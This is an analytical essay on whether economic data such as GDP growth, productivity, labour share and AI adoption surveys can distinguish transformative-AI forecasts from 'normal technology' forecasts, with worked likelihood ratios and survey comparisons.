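In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its capabilities will improve. In his view, sceptics and enthusiasts disagree much less about how quickly AI will spread or how well it can replace human services.

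Karger and colleagues tested this by fitting a probability distribution to each economist's answers and pooling the results. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts, according to whether it fell within or between scenarios and whether it came from each forecaster's own uncertainty or from disagreement among forecasters.

| Part of the total variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
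|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement among economists accounts for only 16.4% of the variance in their forecasts of growth to 2030, and nearly all of that disagreement is about how a given level of AI progress would affect the economy. The remaining 83.6% of the variance comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast.

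This seems to refute Cunningham, but the last row would be small in any group that expects AI to have modest effects. Its size is

(gap in expected growth between the rapid scenario and the others)² × (variance, across forecasters, of the probability they give the rapid scenario).

The published percentages imply a gap of about one percentage point. Half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7% and 20%. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

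An invented example in the same paper shows the effect of a larger gap. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while Forecaster B gives it 10% and expects 6%. Both expect growth of a little over 2% or less otherwise. In this example, disagreement about the scenario makes up 11% of the variance and disagreement about its effects only 3%, which is Cunningham's result. The survey therefore shows that these economists expect the arrival of very capable AI to change growth by about a point, not that its arrival is unimportant to the argument in general.

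The method has two weaknesses. First, it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. This error is probably small, because median growth is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, a gap that would account for one or two of the 16 points. Second, participants may have interpreted the same scenario description differently. Karger's team think this mattered little, because the written explanations mostly departed from the rapid scenario in the same way, with faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots.

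More seriously, the pooled results cap growth at 10%, so someone who expects 30% growth in the rapid scenario counts as expecting 10%. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above the cap. The cap hides part of the disagreement about AI's effects. It also shrinks the difference in growth between scenarios, which makes disagreement about the rapid scenario's arrival matter less. It is hard to know which of these two distortions is larger.

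Bayesian Investor objects to separating capability from diffusion. Treating them as separate questions may be reasonable over the next few years, but over ten years or more, AI that can create companies and mostly run them could spread before existing firms reorganise. How quickly AI spreads would then depend on how capable it is, so a forecaster who assumes the usual lags is also making an assumption about capability. This is a good objection to the 2050 figures but a weaker one to the 2030 figures, because few such companies would have had long to grow by then.

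*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* fit Cunningham's description rather well. They disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will come within a decade, so the evidence that matters to their dispute is about capability. Most of the surveyed economists, by contrast, could watch the rapid scenario arrive and keep a forecast near 3%. A benchmark score would tell them very little. To change their minds, they would need to see a large economic response in a field where AI had already reached the rapid level. Software might be the first such field. If AI surpassed every freelance software engineer at no greater cost, the quantity and price of new software would show how much of the gain gets past the remaining bottlenecks.

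### What growth to 2030 could reveal

The economists' answers also imply a likelihood ratio for the GDP figures. In the pooled distribution for growth to 2030, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.73% and 4.56% overall, and 1.21% and 6.42% in the rapid scenario. A normal curve fitted to the overall percentiles has a mean of 2.6% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One fitted to the rapid-scenario percentiles has a mean of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The likelihood ratio for any growth rate is the height of the rapid curve at that rate divided by the height of the overall curve.

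| Average growth to 2030 | Height, overall | Height, rapid scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.42 | 2.1 |

Growth of 3% would be slight evidence against the rapid scenario. It is well above the recent trend, but economists think it quite possible without very capable AI. Even growth of 5%, twice what they expect, would give a likelihood ratio of only about 2 in favor of the rapid scenario.

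These ratios are a little too close to one, because the overall forecast already includes the rapid scenario at a probability of 14%. Removing it means subtracting 14% of the rapid curve from the overall curve and dividing the rest by 0.86. The ratio at 5% growth then rises to 2.6, and the ratio at 3% growth falls from 0.70 to 0.67. Growth of 5% would therefore raise the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to about 30%, and growth of 3% would lower it to about 10%.

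The normal curves are only an approximation. The rapid distribution is skewed, with a median of 3.4% rather than the fitted curve's 3.8%, so the true ratio at 3% is probably closer to one. The upper tail can be checked without the curves. A quarter of the rapid distribution lies above 4.72%, compared with less than a tenth of the overall distribution, so growth above that rate has a ratio of at least 2.5, or 3.3 if the rapid scenario is excluded from the comparison. Even growth that high, measured over five years of national accounts, would be only modest evidence for the rapid scenario.

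Labor force participation is no better at separating the two kinds of forecast. A fall to 59% by 2030, almost exactly what economists expect in the rapid scenario, has a ratio of about 0.9 by the same method.

These ratios all compare economists' expectations for different states of AI, not the transformative-AI forecast with the normal-technology forecast. Later decades are far more useful for that second comparison. Bayesian Investor forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11%. The median economist's 90th percentile for the late 2040s is 7%, even in the rapid scenario. Growth in the 2040s could therefore decide between these two forecasts. But Bayesian Investor's median date for the first obvious macroeconomic effects is early 2030, so ordinary growth before then would not much surprise even this forecaster.

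### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends monthly surveys over three years to computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them. Repeated surveys can show whether people change their forecasts as evidence comes in, which a single survey cannot.

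In February 2026 the panel answered a short version of the survey by Karger and colleagues, covering the three scenarios, GDP growth, labor force participation and the distribution of wealth. The 231 experts included 54 economists, whose median probability for the rapid scenario was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Their median for the slow scenario was 25%, compared with 40%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 23%, compared with 15%. Some of the difference may be because experts changed their minds, since the main survey had begun four months earlier, and some may be because the mix of people was different.

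The economic forecasts hardly differed between the two samples. If the rapid scenario adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points raises expected growth by only a tenth of a point. Economists can therefore become much more optimistic about AI without visibly changing their GDP forecasts, so a steady forecast doesn't show that they have ignored the news about AI.

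LEAP's scenarios also cover science. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. It also writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes every software engineer. Experts who expect the scientific advances but not the novels still have to pick the scenario that fits best overall, so the answers only roughly measure how many experts expect AI to automate invention.

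A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, pointed out another problem with the wording. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and most of the others the moderate one, should answer 30% for the rapid scenario, even if she thinks it has almost no chance of being the most common choice. The reader was not certain that this was an error, but it is a good reason not to read the panel's early averages, such as 23% for the rapid scenario, as plain probabilities.

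### The search for questions that would change minds

Before either project, the institute had looked directly for near-term questions that could settle a long-term dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could be expected to change their beliefs the most.

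When researchers paired concerned participants with sceptics, the average gap between the two forecasts in a pair was 22.7 percentage points. The question expected to narrow this gap most was whether, before 2030, an organisation that tests AI systems would find that one had highly dangerous abilities. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by 1.2 points, or about a twentieth. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement, and long discussion didn't remove it.

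This dispute is about catastrophe rather than growth, but it presents the same difficulty that arose at the joint *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* workshop.

Measuring the gap in percentage points makes near-term evidence look weaker than it is. Suppose a dangerous-abilities finding had a likelihood ratio of ten for both groups. The concerned group would go from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both groups would have updated substantially, yet the gap between them would have grown from about 20 points to about 70. To test the two AI forecasts, it would be more useful to ask each side beforehand for its likelihood ratios.

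## What productivity and labour statistics show

Official statistics can show whether growth has already moved outside the range consistent with both forecasts. American productivity growth is higher than in the weak 2010s but still well within that range.

Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November. These businesses produce about three quarters of GDP. Compared with the previous quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, with output growing at 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%. The bureau plans to publish its first revision on 8 December.

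Labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is also 2.2%, so growth has returned to its historical rate. Year-on-year growth slowed during 2026, while AI systems were improving quickly, from 2.8% in the first quarter to 2.3% in the second and 2.1% in the third.

Total factor productivity has grown more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts growth at 0.8% in 2025. The table *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve's online database, gives 1.6% for 2023 and 1.5% for 2024.

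The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), also adjusts for utilisation, which is how hard firms work the people and machines they already have. If a factory runs its machines longer because orders have picked up, its output rises without an improvement in technology. In the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP rose by 1.1%, but estimated utilisation rose by 1.5%, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%. American firms are unlikely to have become worse at making things, so some of that fall is probably measurement error. The estimate dates from August, before the government revised GDP.

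### Noise, revisions and the business cycle

Quarterly productivity growth varies too much to reveal a trend. Between the start of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, it ranged from −0.1% to 4.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that economists had expected 2.8% for the latest quarter. The actual figure, 3.6%, exceeded that forecast by only about half a standard deviation.

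First estimates are also unreliable. The March 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs* put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, and the August edition put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%. The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, recorded the first estimates for the third quarter of 2025 and, in *Q1 2026* (2026), for the first quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | First estimate | November 2026 estimate |
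|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The average revision, up or down, is 0.8 percentage points, larger than most estimates of what AI will add to growth in a year. Revisions can also reverse direction. According to Quartz (2026), the bureau cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3% in June, then raised it to 1.4% by November.

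Annual figures are usually revised less, but not always. The November release raised its estimate of 2025 productivity growth from 2.1% to 2.3% for nonfarm businesses, but lowered it from 2.9% to 2.1% for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP. The earlier figures showed corporate productivity growing slightly faster in 2025 than in 2024, while the revised figures showed it growing more slowly.

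The starting date affects measured productivity growth as much as the revisions do. In May 2026, the Productivity Institute put growth at 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, but at only 1.4% a year since the start of 2021. The pandemic explains much of the difference. When restaurants and shops laid off staff in 2020, the remaining jobs had a higher average output per hour, so measured productivity jumped even though nobody was working better. The figure counted from 2021 is lower because it leaves out that jump but includes its reversal.

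Ordinary business cycles have a similar effect, because firms tend to keep staff they don't fully need during a slowdown and work them harder in the recovery. Political events also add noise. Spiegel (2026), in *Prospects for AI-related Activity Add to Uncertainty Around the Economic Outlook*, attributes part of the late-2025 GDP slowdown to the federal government shutdown.

### Data centres in the growth figures

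Spending on AI raises GDP before anyone uses the AI. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a commentary from an investment manager, attributes much of recent growth to AI investment, which adds to output but needs few workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units in 100 hours, and building a data centre adds one unit of output but only 0.3 hours of work. Output per hour rises by 0.7% before anyone uses the data centre.

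AI companies' investment adds less to GDP than they spend, because much of their equipment comes from abroad. Statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, which leaves GDP unchanged.

GSFM also argues that productivity looks strong simply because employment barely grew in 2025 while GDP kept rising. Output per worker rises by definition when GDP grows faster than employment, but this does not explain why firms could produce more without more staff.

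Once a data centre is running, it also raises labour productivity by giving each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes this effect, so comparing the two measures helps to show whether firms have become more efficient or just better equipped. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares them for American businesses, using a measure of TFP that also excludes changes in utilisation and in workers' skills and experience.

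| Period | Growth in output per hour | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% a year | 0.7% a year |

Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Investment and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Some of the investment is spending on AI, so AI may well have raised growth already. But it would have done so through spending to build and install it, and both forecasts are compatible with heavy investment before the results are known.

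### The productivity J-curve

Weak TFP growth counts less strongly against the transformative-AI forecast because measured productivity often lags behind real improvements. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and national accounts leave out most of that work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

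Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, so measured output falls to 95. The five are creating something valuable, but statisticians do not record it as output. When they finish, they return to their usual work, and the 100 workers together make 110 units a day. Measured productivity has fallen by 5% and then risen by 16%, although the technology raised each worker's output by 10%.

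Under the J-curve explanation, unrecorded reorganisation work can hide growth only while firms devote an increasing share of their time to it. If 5% of workers were always reorganising their firms, measured output would be 5% too low every year, but its growth rate would be right. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, the share would have to rise by about a point each year, reaching about 3% of working hours. That is a lot, though not impossible. Surveys of how employees spend their time could check for such a rise. Without that evidence, the J-curve could be used to explain away any weak productivity figure.

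Computers are the usual precedent for AI's effect on productivity. Heavy investment in information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s did not at first make the economy more efficient, and the gains came later (Fortune, 2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tests whether something similar is happening now. Its statistical model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and estimates the probability of being in each. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of being in a high-growth period was 57% using labour productivity and 21% using total factor productivity.

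The economists also ran their model on data that ended in 1997, after the computer boom had begun. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was again higher, but neither established that a boom was under way. The test used later, revised figures, so the evidence available at the time would have been even less clear.

The resemblance to the mid-1990s is a reason to expect better productivity figures, but not to prefer the transformative-AI forecast, since a normal technology could also produce such a boom.

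### How long a shift takes to show

A simple formula gives the number of years before a change in the growth rate stands out from the noise:

years needed ≈ (2 × standard deviation ÷ shift)².

The standard error of an average over *n* years is the average's typical distance from the true rate. It equals the yearly standard deviation divided by √*n*. The formula gives the number of years at which the shift is twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

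The table assumes that annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The middle column treats the old growth rate as known exactly. The last column allows for the uncertainty in estimating that rate from the 12 years between 2007 and 2019.

| Shift in annual growth | Years needed, old rate known | Years needed, old rate estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 576 | Never |
| 0.7 points | 12 | Centuries |
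| 1 point | 6 | 11 |
| 3 points | 0.6 | 0.7 |

"Never" means that the old rate is too uncertain to confirm the shift, however many years of new data are added. With only 12 years of earlier data, this is true of any shift much smaller than 0.7 points. A longer comparison period would reduce the error, but it would also include the computer boom, so the old rate would become an average of decades of fast and slow growth.

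The standard deviation of 1.2 points is a round working value. Quarterly labour productivity since 2024 implies a yearly standard deviation of about 0.7 points, if the quarters are independent. Annual TFP growth from 2021 to 2025 gives 1.8 points, because it includes a rise of 3.9% in 2021 and a fall of 1.1% in 2022. If the old growth rate is known, a one-point shift would take about two years to detect at the lower value and thirteen at the higher one.

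Other assumptions also make the formula underestimate how long it takes to detect a shift. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so ten years of data contain less information than ten independent observations. After the stated number of years, a real shift has only a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, and an 80% chance takes about twice as long. The formula also assumes the whole shift arrives at once. If AI added 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.4 in the second and so on, the average would take eight years to cross the threshold, and by then growth would be 1.6 points above the old rate.

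Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the latest figures don't show a clear change in growth. Even a clear change would have several possible causes, including AI.

A shift in productivity growth that began in January 2027 would have to be about 1.5 percentage points to be detectable by the end of 2029. Aghion and Bunel estimate that electricity and information technology raised growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points, so AI could match either of them and its effect might still not be detectable by 2030. This makes productivity figures a poor test of whether AI is useful. They are a reasonably quick test of whether growth has become explosive, because a shift of 3 points or more would show up much sooner.

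Checking for such a shift every quarter will also produce false alarms. Growth above 4% in both the second and third quarters of 2025 looked like an acceleration, but it then fell to 1.2%. Even if underlying growth hasn't changed, an observer who reacts to any quarter more than two standard deviations above the old average has about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in three years. Waiting for a full year of high growth and the first annual revision would remove most of these false alarms.

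The latest productivity figure barely favours either forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that the transformative-AI forecast implied productivity growth of 2.5% for the past year and the normal-technology forecast implied 2.2%. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points around each forecast, the actual growth of 2.1% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 for transformative AI over normal technology. An observer who began at even odds would now give the transformative-AI forecast a 49% probability.

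### Attempts to credit AI

Comparing industries could reveal an effect that does not show in national averages. If AI caused the recent improvement, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Li compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024–2025 with its contribution in 2006–2019. Census surveys show the highest AI adoption in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services increased its contribution more than other industries did.

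This is mild evidence against a large effect so far. Two years is a short period for noisy industry data, and statisticians have trouble measuring the output of services such as education. The surveys record whether firms use AI, not how much work it does for them. The result for professional services is also hard to interpret, because one industry out of four might easily do well by chance.

Capital Economics, a consultancy, took the opposite view when the figures for the third quarter of 2025 came out. It argued that AI was already bringing lasting benefits well beyond the value of data-centre investment. It cited American productivity growth of 1.9% in a year, roughly double the pace of the decade before the pandemic and clearly faster than in other developed economies.

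Most rich countries have access to the same AI models, so if the models alone raised productivity, growth should have improved in Europe and Japan too. The American lead could instead come from faster adoption, the investment boom or causes unrelated to AI, and total growth rates can't separate these. The size of the improvement over the past also depends on the dates compared. Capital Economics puts productivity growth before the pandemic at around 1%, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 1.5% for the whole cycle from 2007 to 2019. The faster growth that Capital Economics highlighted did not last, and growth was at or below 2.1% in each of the next three quarters.

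Firm-level studies can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. The Productivity Institute sees early signs of benefits in large firms, although adoption is still limited. But well-run firms tend to adopt new tools first, so adopters may be more productive for reasons that predate their use of AI. A convincing study would need to show that adopters' growth improved after adoption, compared with similar firms that adopted later.

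Hours of use also give a rough estimate of AI's contribution. Karger and colleagues reported that people used generative AI in about 3.35% of American working hours in 2024. If it made them a quarter more productive in those hours, total output would be about 0.8% higher, or 0.4 points of growth a year if the gain built up over two years. That is enough to matter economically, but by the formula above it would take 36 years to detect. The estimate assumes that people turned all the time they saved into extra output.

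### Jobs and young workers

Employment offers a second test, because strong AGI would leave many displaced workers without new tasks to move to. The national totals show no sign of this. The American unemployment rate was 4.1% in July 2026 and had stayed close to that since late 2024. But employers added an average of only 44,300 jobs a month over the six months to July, and cut about 23,000 in July itself.

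Hiring can be slow because AI has reduced firms' need for workers or because too few people are looking for work. If only demand for workers had fallen, unemployment should have risen, so Li infers that demand and supply slowed together. She considers this a risk because unemployment could rise if demand fell further.

AI might affect entry-level workers before it affects aggregate statistics, because their work is often routine and firms can cut entry-level jobs by hiring less rather than dismissing anyone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. In the first edition of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of young workers in less exposed occupations. They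 compared jobs within the same firm to remove the effect of anything that hits all of a firm's jobs equally, such as a loss of customers.

Such a comparison cannot control for a shock that specifically hits junior staff in exposed occupations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt junior programmers even without AI. The decline also began in late 2022, when few firms were using language models seriously. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly answer the objection about tech hiring, since they also found the pattern outside computer occupations. The timing is harder to explain, at least for the first months of the decline.

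Even if AI caused the whole decline, that would fit both forecasts. Earlier technologies also destroyed entry-level jobs, and the people who would have taken them found other work. Following young people who fail to get jobs in exposed occupations would be more informative. If most of them soon find work elsewhere at similar pay, AI is affecting them as a normal technology would. If they can't, and experienced workers then begin to have the same trouble, the transformative-AI forecast becomes more likely.

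### Labour's share of output

Workers received 53.0% of nonfarm business output in pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If machines did most of the work, most income could go to their owners, so one might expect very capable AI to reduce the workers' share.

The fall began long before generative AI, though. Labour's share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, 2026) and 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, a record low at the time (Fortune, 2026). New record lows are normal in a series with a downward trend. A faster decline could be informative, and there has been one. The share shrank by an average of 0.7% a year between those two dates, but by 1.6% over the latest year (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

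The bureau's own figures suggest a cause. Labour's share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than the money value of what an hour of work produces:

change in labour's share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in output prices.

For the year to the third quarter of 2026, this gives 4.5 − 2.1 − 4.1 = −1.7%, which matches the official figure apart from rounding. Productivity grew no faster than in 2025, but output prices rose by 4.1%, compared with 2.4% in 2025. If prices had risen by 2.4%, with pay and productivity unchanged, labour's share would not have fallen. This calculation overstates the effect of prices, because pay would probably have grown more slowly with lower inflation, but a burst of inflation still seems a more likely cause of the recent drop than machines replacing workers. AI would be a more likely cause if productivity outgrew real pay by enough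 to keep the share falling this fast in years of ordinary inflation.

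## How fast and how deeply AI is being adopted

The two camps disagree about how fast AI is spreading today, even though adoption should be easier to observe than productivity growth because researchers can ask people whether they use AI.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes AI's "unprecedented adoption speed". In 2025, 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023. By comparison, electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months.

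Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before they answer, less than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual comparison between ChatGPT and services such as Instagram, which grow slowly at first because they are only useful once other people have joined. After its first two months, ChatGPT apparently took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

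The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5 automatically chose the model for the user, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that this raised the use of thinking models dramatically. Users hadn't learned anything new, so the low figure must partly have reflected a confusing menu, which OpenAI could fix in a single release. But their argument depends mainly on barriers that no product release can remove, such as the need to reorganise a hospital.

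Narayanan and Kapoor promised to analyze the speed of diffusion fully in a later essay. In early June 2026, the newest posts on their site were instead about a test of Google's AI agents and the case against emergency regulation.

Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report on a survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch. By comparison, about 20% used the internet two years after its launch, or a personal computer (PC) three years after its launch. At work, however, AI had spread about as fast as the PC, according to the economists who ran the survey. AI's faster start outside work is not very surprising, since PCs were expensive and AI runs on devices that people already own.

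### Why the rates differ

Published AI adoption rates for the United States in late 2025 range from about 10% to 78%. Most come from three surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares their methods.

The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individual workers whether they use generative AI for their jobs. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks senior executives about their firms and gives larger employers more weight.

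| Survey | What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, old question | Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | Just under 10% |
| Census, new question | Firms that use AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census, new question | Workers whose firm uses AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
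| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses language models | November 2025 | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | November 2025 | 78% |

A change in the survey question's wording alone nearly doubled the Census Bureau's measured rate of AI use among businesses. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The writer Dror Poleg marks the change as a break in his chart of the series so that readers don't mistake the jump for growth.

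The measured adoption rate also depends heavily on whether it counts firms or workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If all of these firms used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be about 1% when counted by firm and 56% when each firm is weighted by its number of workers.

Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because of differences in sampling and weighting. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the bureau's results by employment and gets 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census rate of 18% and the executives' 78%. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may think the question refers to substantial use, while executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

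People who answer surveys on behalf of their firms may also not know whether their colleagues use AI. According to the Census paper, 41% of workers are at firms where somebody uses AI for work tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers say they use it themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI, which is implausible. The surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, but Census respondents probably miss a good deal of AI use.

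Polls of workers differ as well. In a Gallup poll from the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American employees said they used AI in their job (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). The Real-Time Population Survey found 45% in May. Gallup's figure is higher partly because it includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

These differences matter less for trends if each survey is compared only with itself. On the new Census question, 18% of firms reported using AI in November 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and the rate reached 22% in July. Large companies are further along. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

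Adoption also varies widely between countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps between the United States and Europe, and between European countries. Differences in workers and firms account for an important share of these gaps. Adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion, since AI companies deployed much the same models on both sides of the Atlantic.

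### What people use AI for

In the Census working paper, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. About two thirds use it only to help people with tasks, not to take over tasks, and 2% of firms report that AI has reduced employment.

Workers show the same pattern. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks have adoption rates above 50%, and the highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

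The survey also found low adoption in work that AI could in principle help with. Standard measures of exposure predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% do. The economists point to sensitive records and the consequences of errors in such cases. But special education teachers use AI at about twice the predicted rate, perhaps because they have more freedom in how they work.

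People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that learning to use it takes time and effort and that use will deepen as more people learn. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect learning curves to slow early adoption. But people who find AI useful are more likely to keep using it for six months, so experience may not cause all of the difference.

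It is less clear whether the average user has come to rely on AI more. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* found that 8% of employees used AI daily in mid-2025, or one in five of those who used it at all. A year later, 15% of employees used it daily, or almost three in ten users. In the Real-Time Population Survey, by contrast, daily use and any use both grew by about 31% in the year to November 2025, so the share of users who used AI daily barely changed.

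AI companies' records show how people use their products, but not how much of the economy's work those products do. Appel and her colleagues at Anthropic sampled conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and sorted them by how much of the task the user handed over. "Directive" conversations, in which the user delegates a whole task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% of the total in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Among businesses that connect Claude to their software, 77% of use fit an automation pattern.

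These figures are probably compatible with the Census finding that most adopters use AI only to help people. The Census counts every firm once, while Anthropic counts traffic, and a few firms that automate heavily can generate most of it. Anthropic's sample also leans towards programming, which made up 36% of conversations with the chatbot.

Delegation may have risen because the models improved, people learned to trust them, or new kinds of customers arrived. Appel and her colleagues also changed the model that classified the conversations. When they repeated the analysis with the older classifier, they still found a rise, but the total share of automated conversations was 45% instead of 49%. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that classifying work from chat logs assigns too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share.

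Anthropic's report also contains evidence for slow diffusion. It finds that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background information, and that some firms may first need to modernise their data and reorganise at considerable cost.

### From users to hours saved

Breadth and depth combine in a simple product:

share of work hours saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours in which they use it × time saved per hour of use.

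The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* supplies most of the numbers for the second quarter of 2026. In a given week, 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, and they used it in 6.3% of all work hours. If they work average hours, this is about 16.1% of their own time. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, AI saved 2.17% of all work hours, or about 34.4% for each hour of use. The product is therefore

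0.392 × 0.161 × 0.344 ≈ 0.0217.

Nearly two fifths of workers use AI in an average week, but it saves only about one hour in 46. Narayanan used the same reasoning in his World Bank talk to argue that adoption was slower than it looked. He estimated that people used AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The 2026 figures are well above the top of both ranges.

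Acemoglu assumes that within ten years AI will bring a 27% saving on 4.6% of the economy's work, which implies a saving of 1.2% of all labour. Workers already report saving almost twice that. But Acemoglu counts only uses that save money after all costs, and workers may overestimate how much time they save. If their answers are even roughly right, his estimate is too low, but that wouldn't show that AI is transformative, because plenty of normal technologies have saved more than 2% of people's time.

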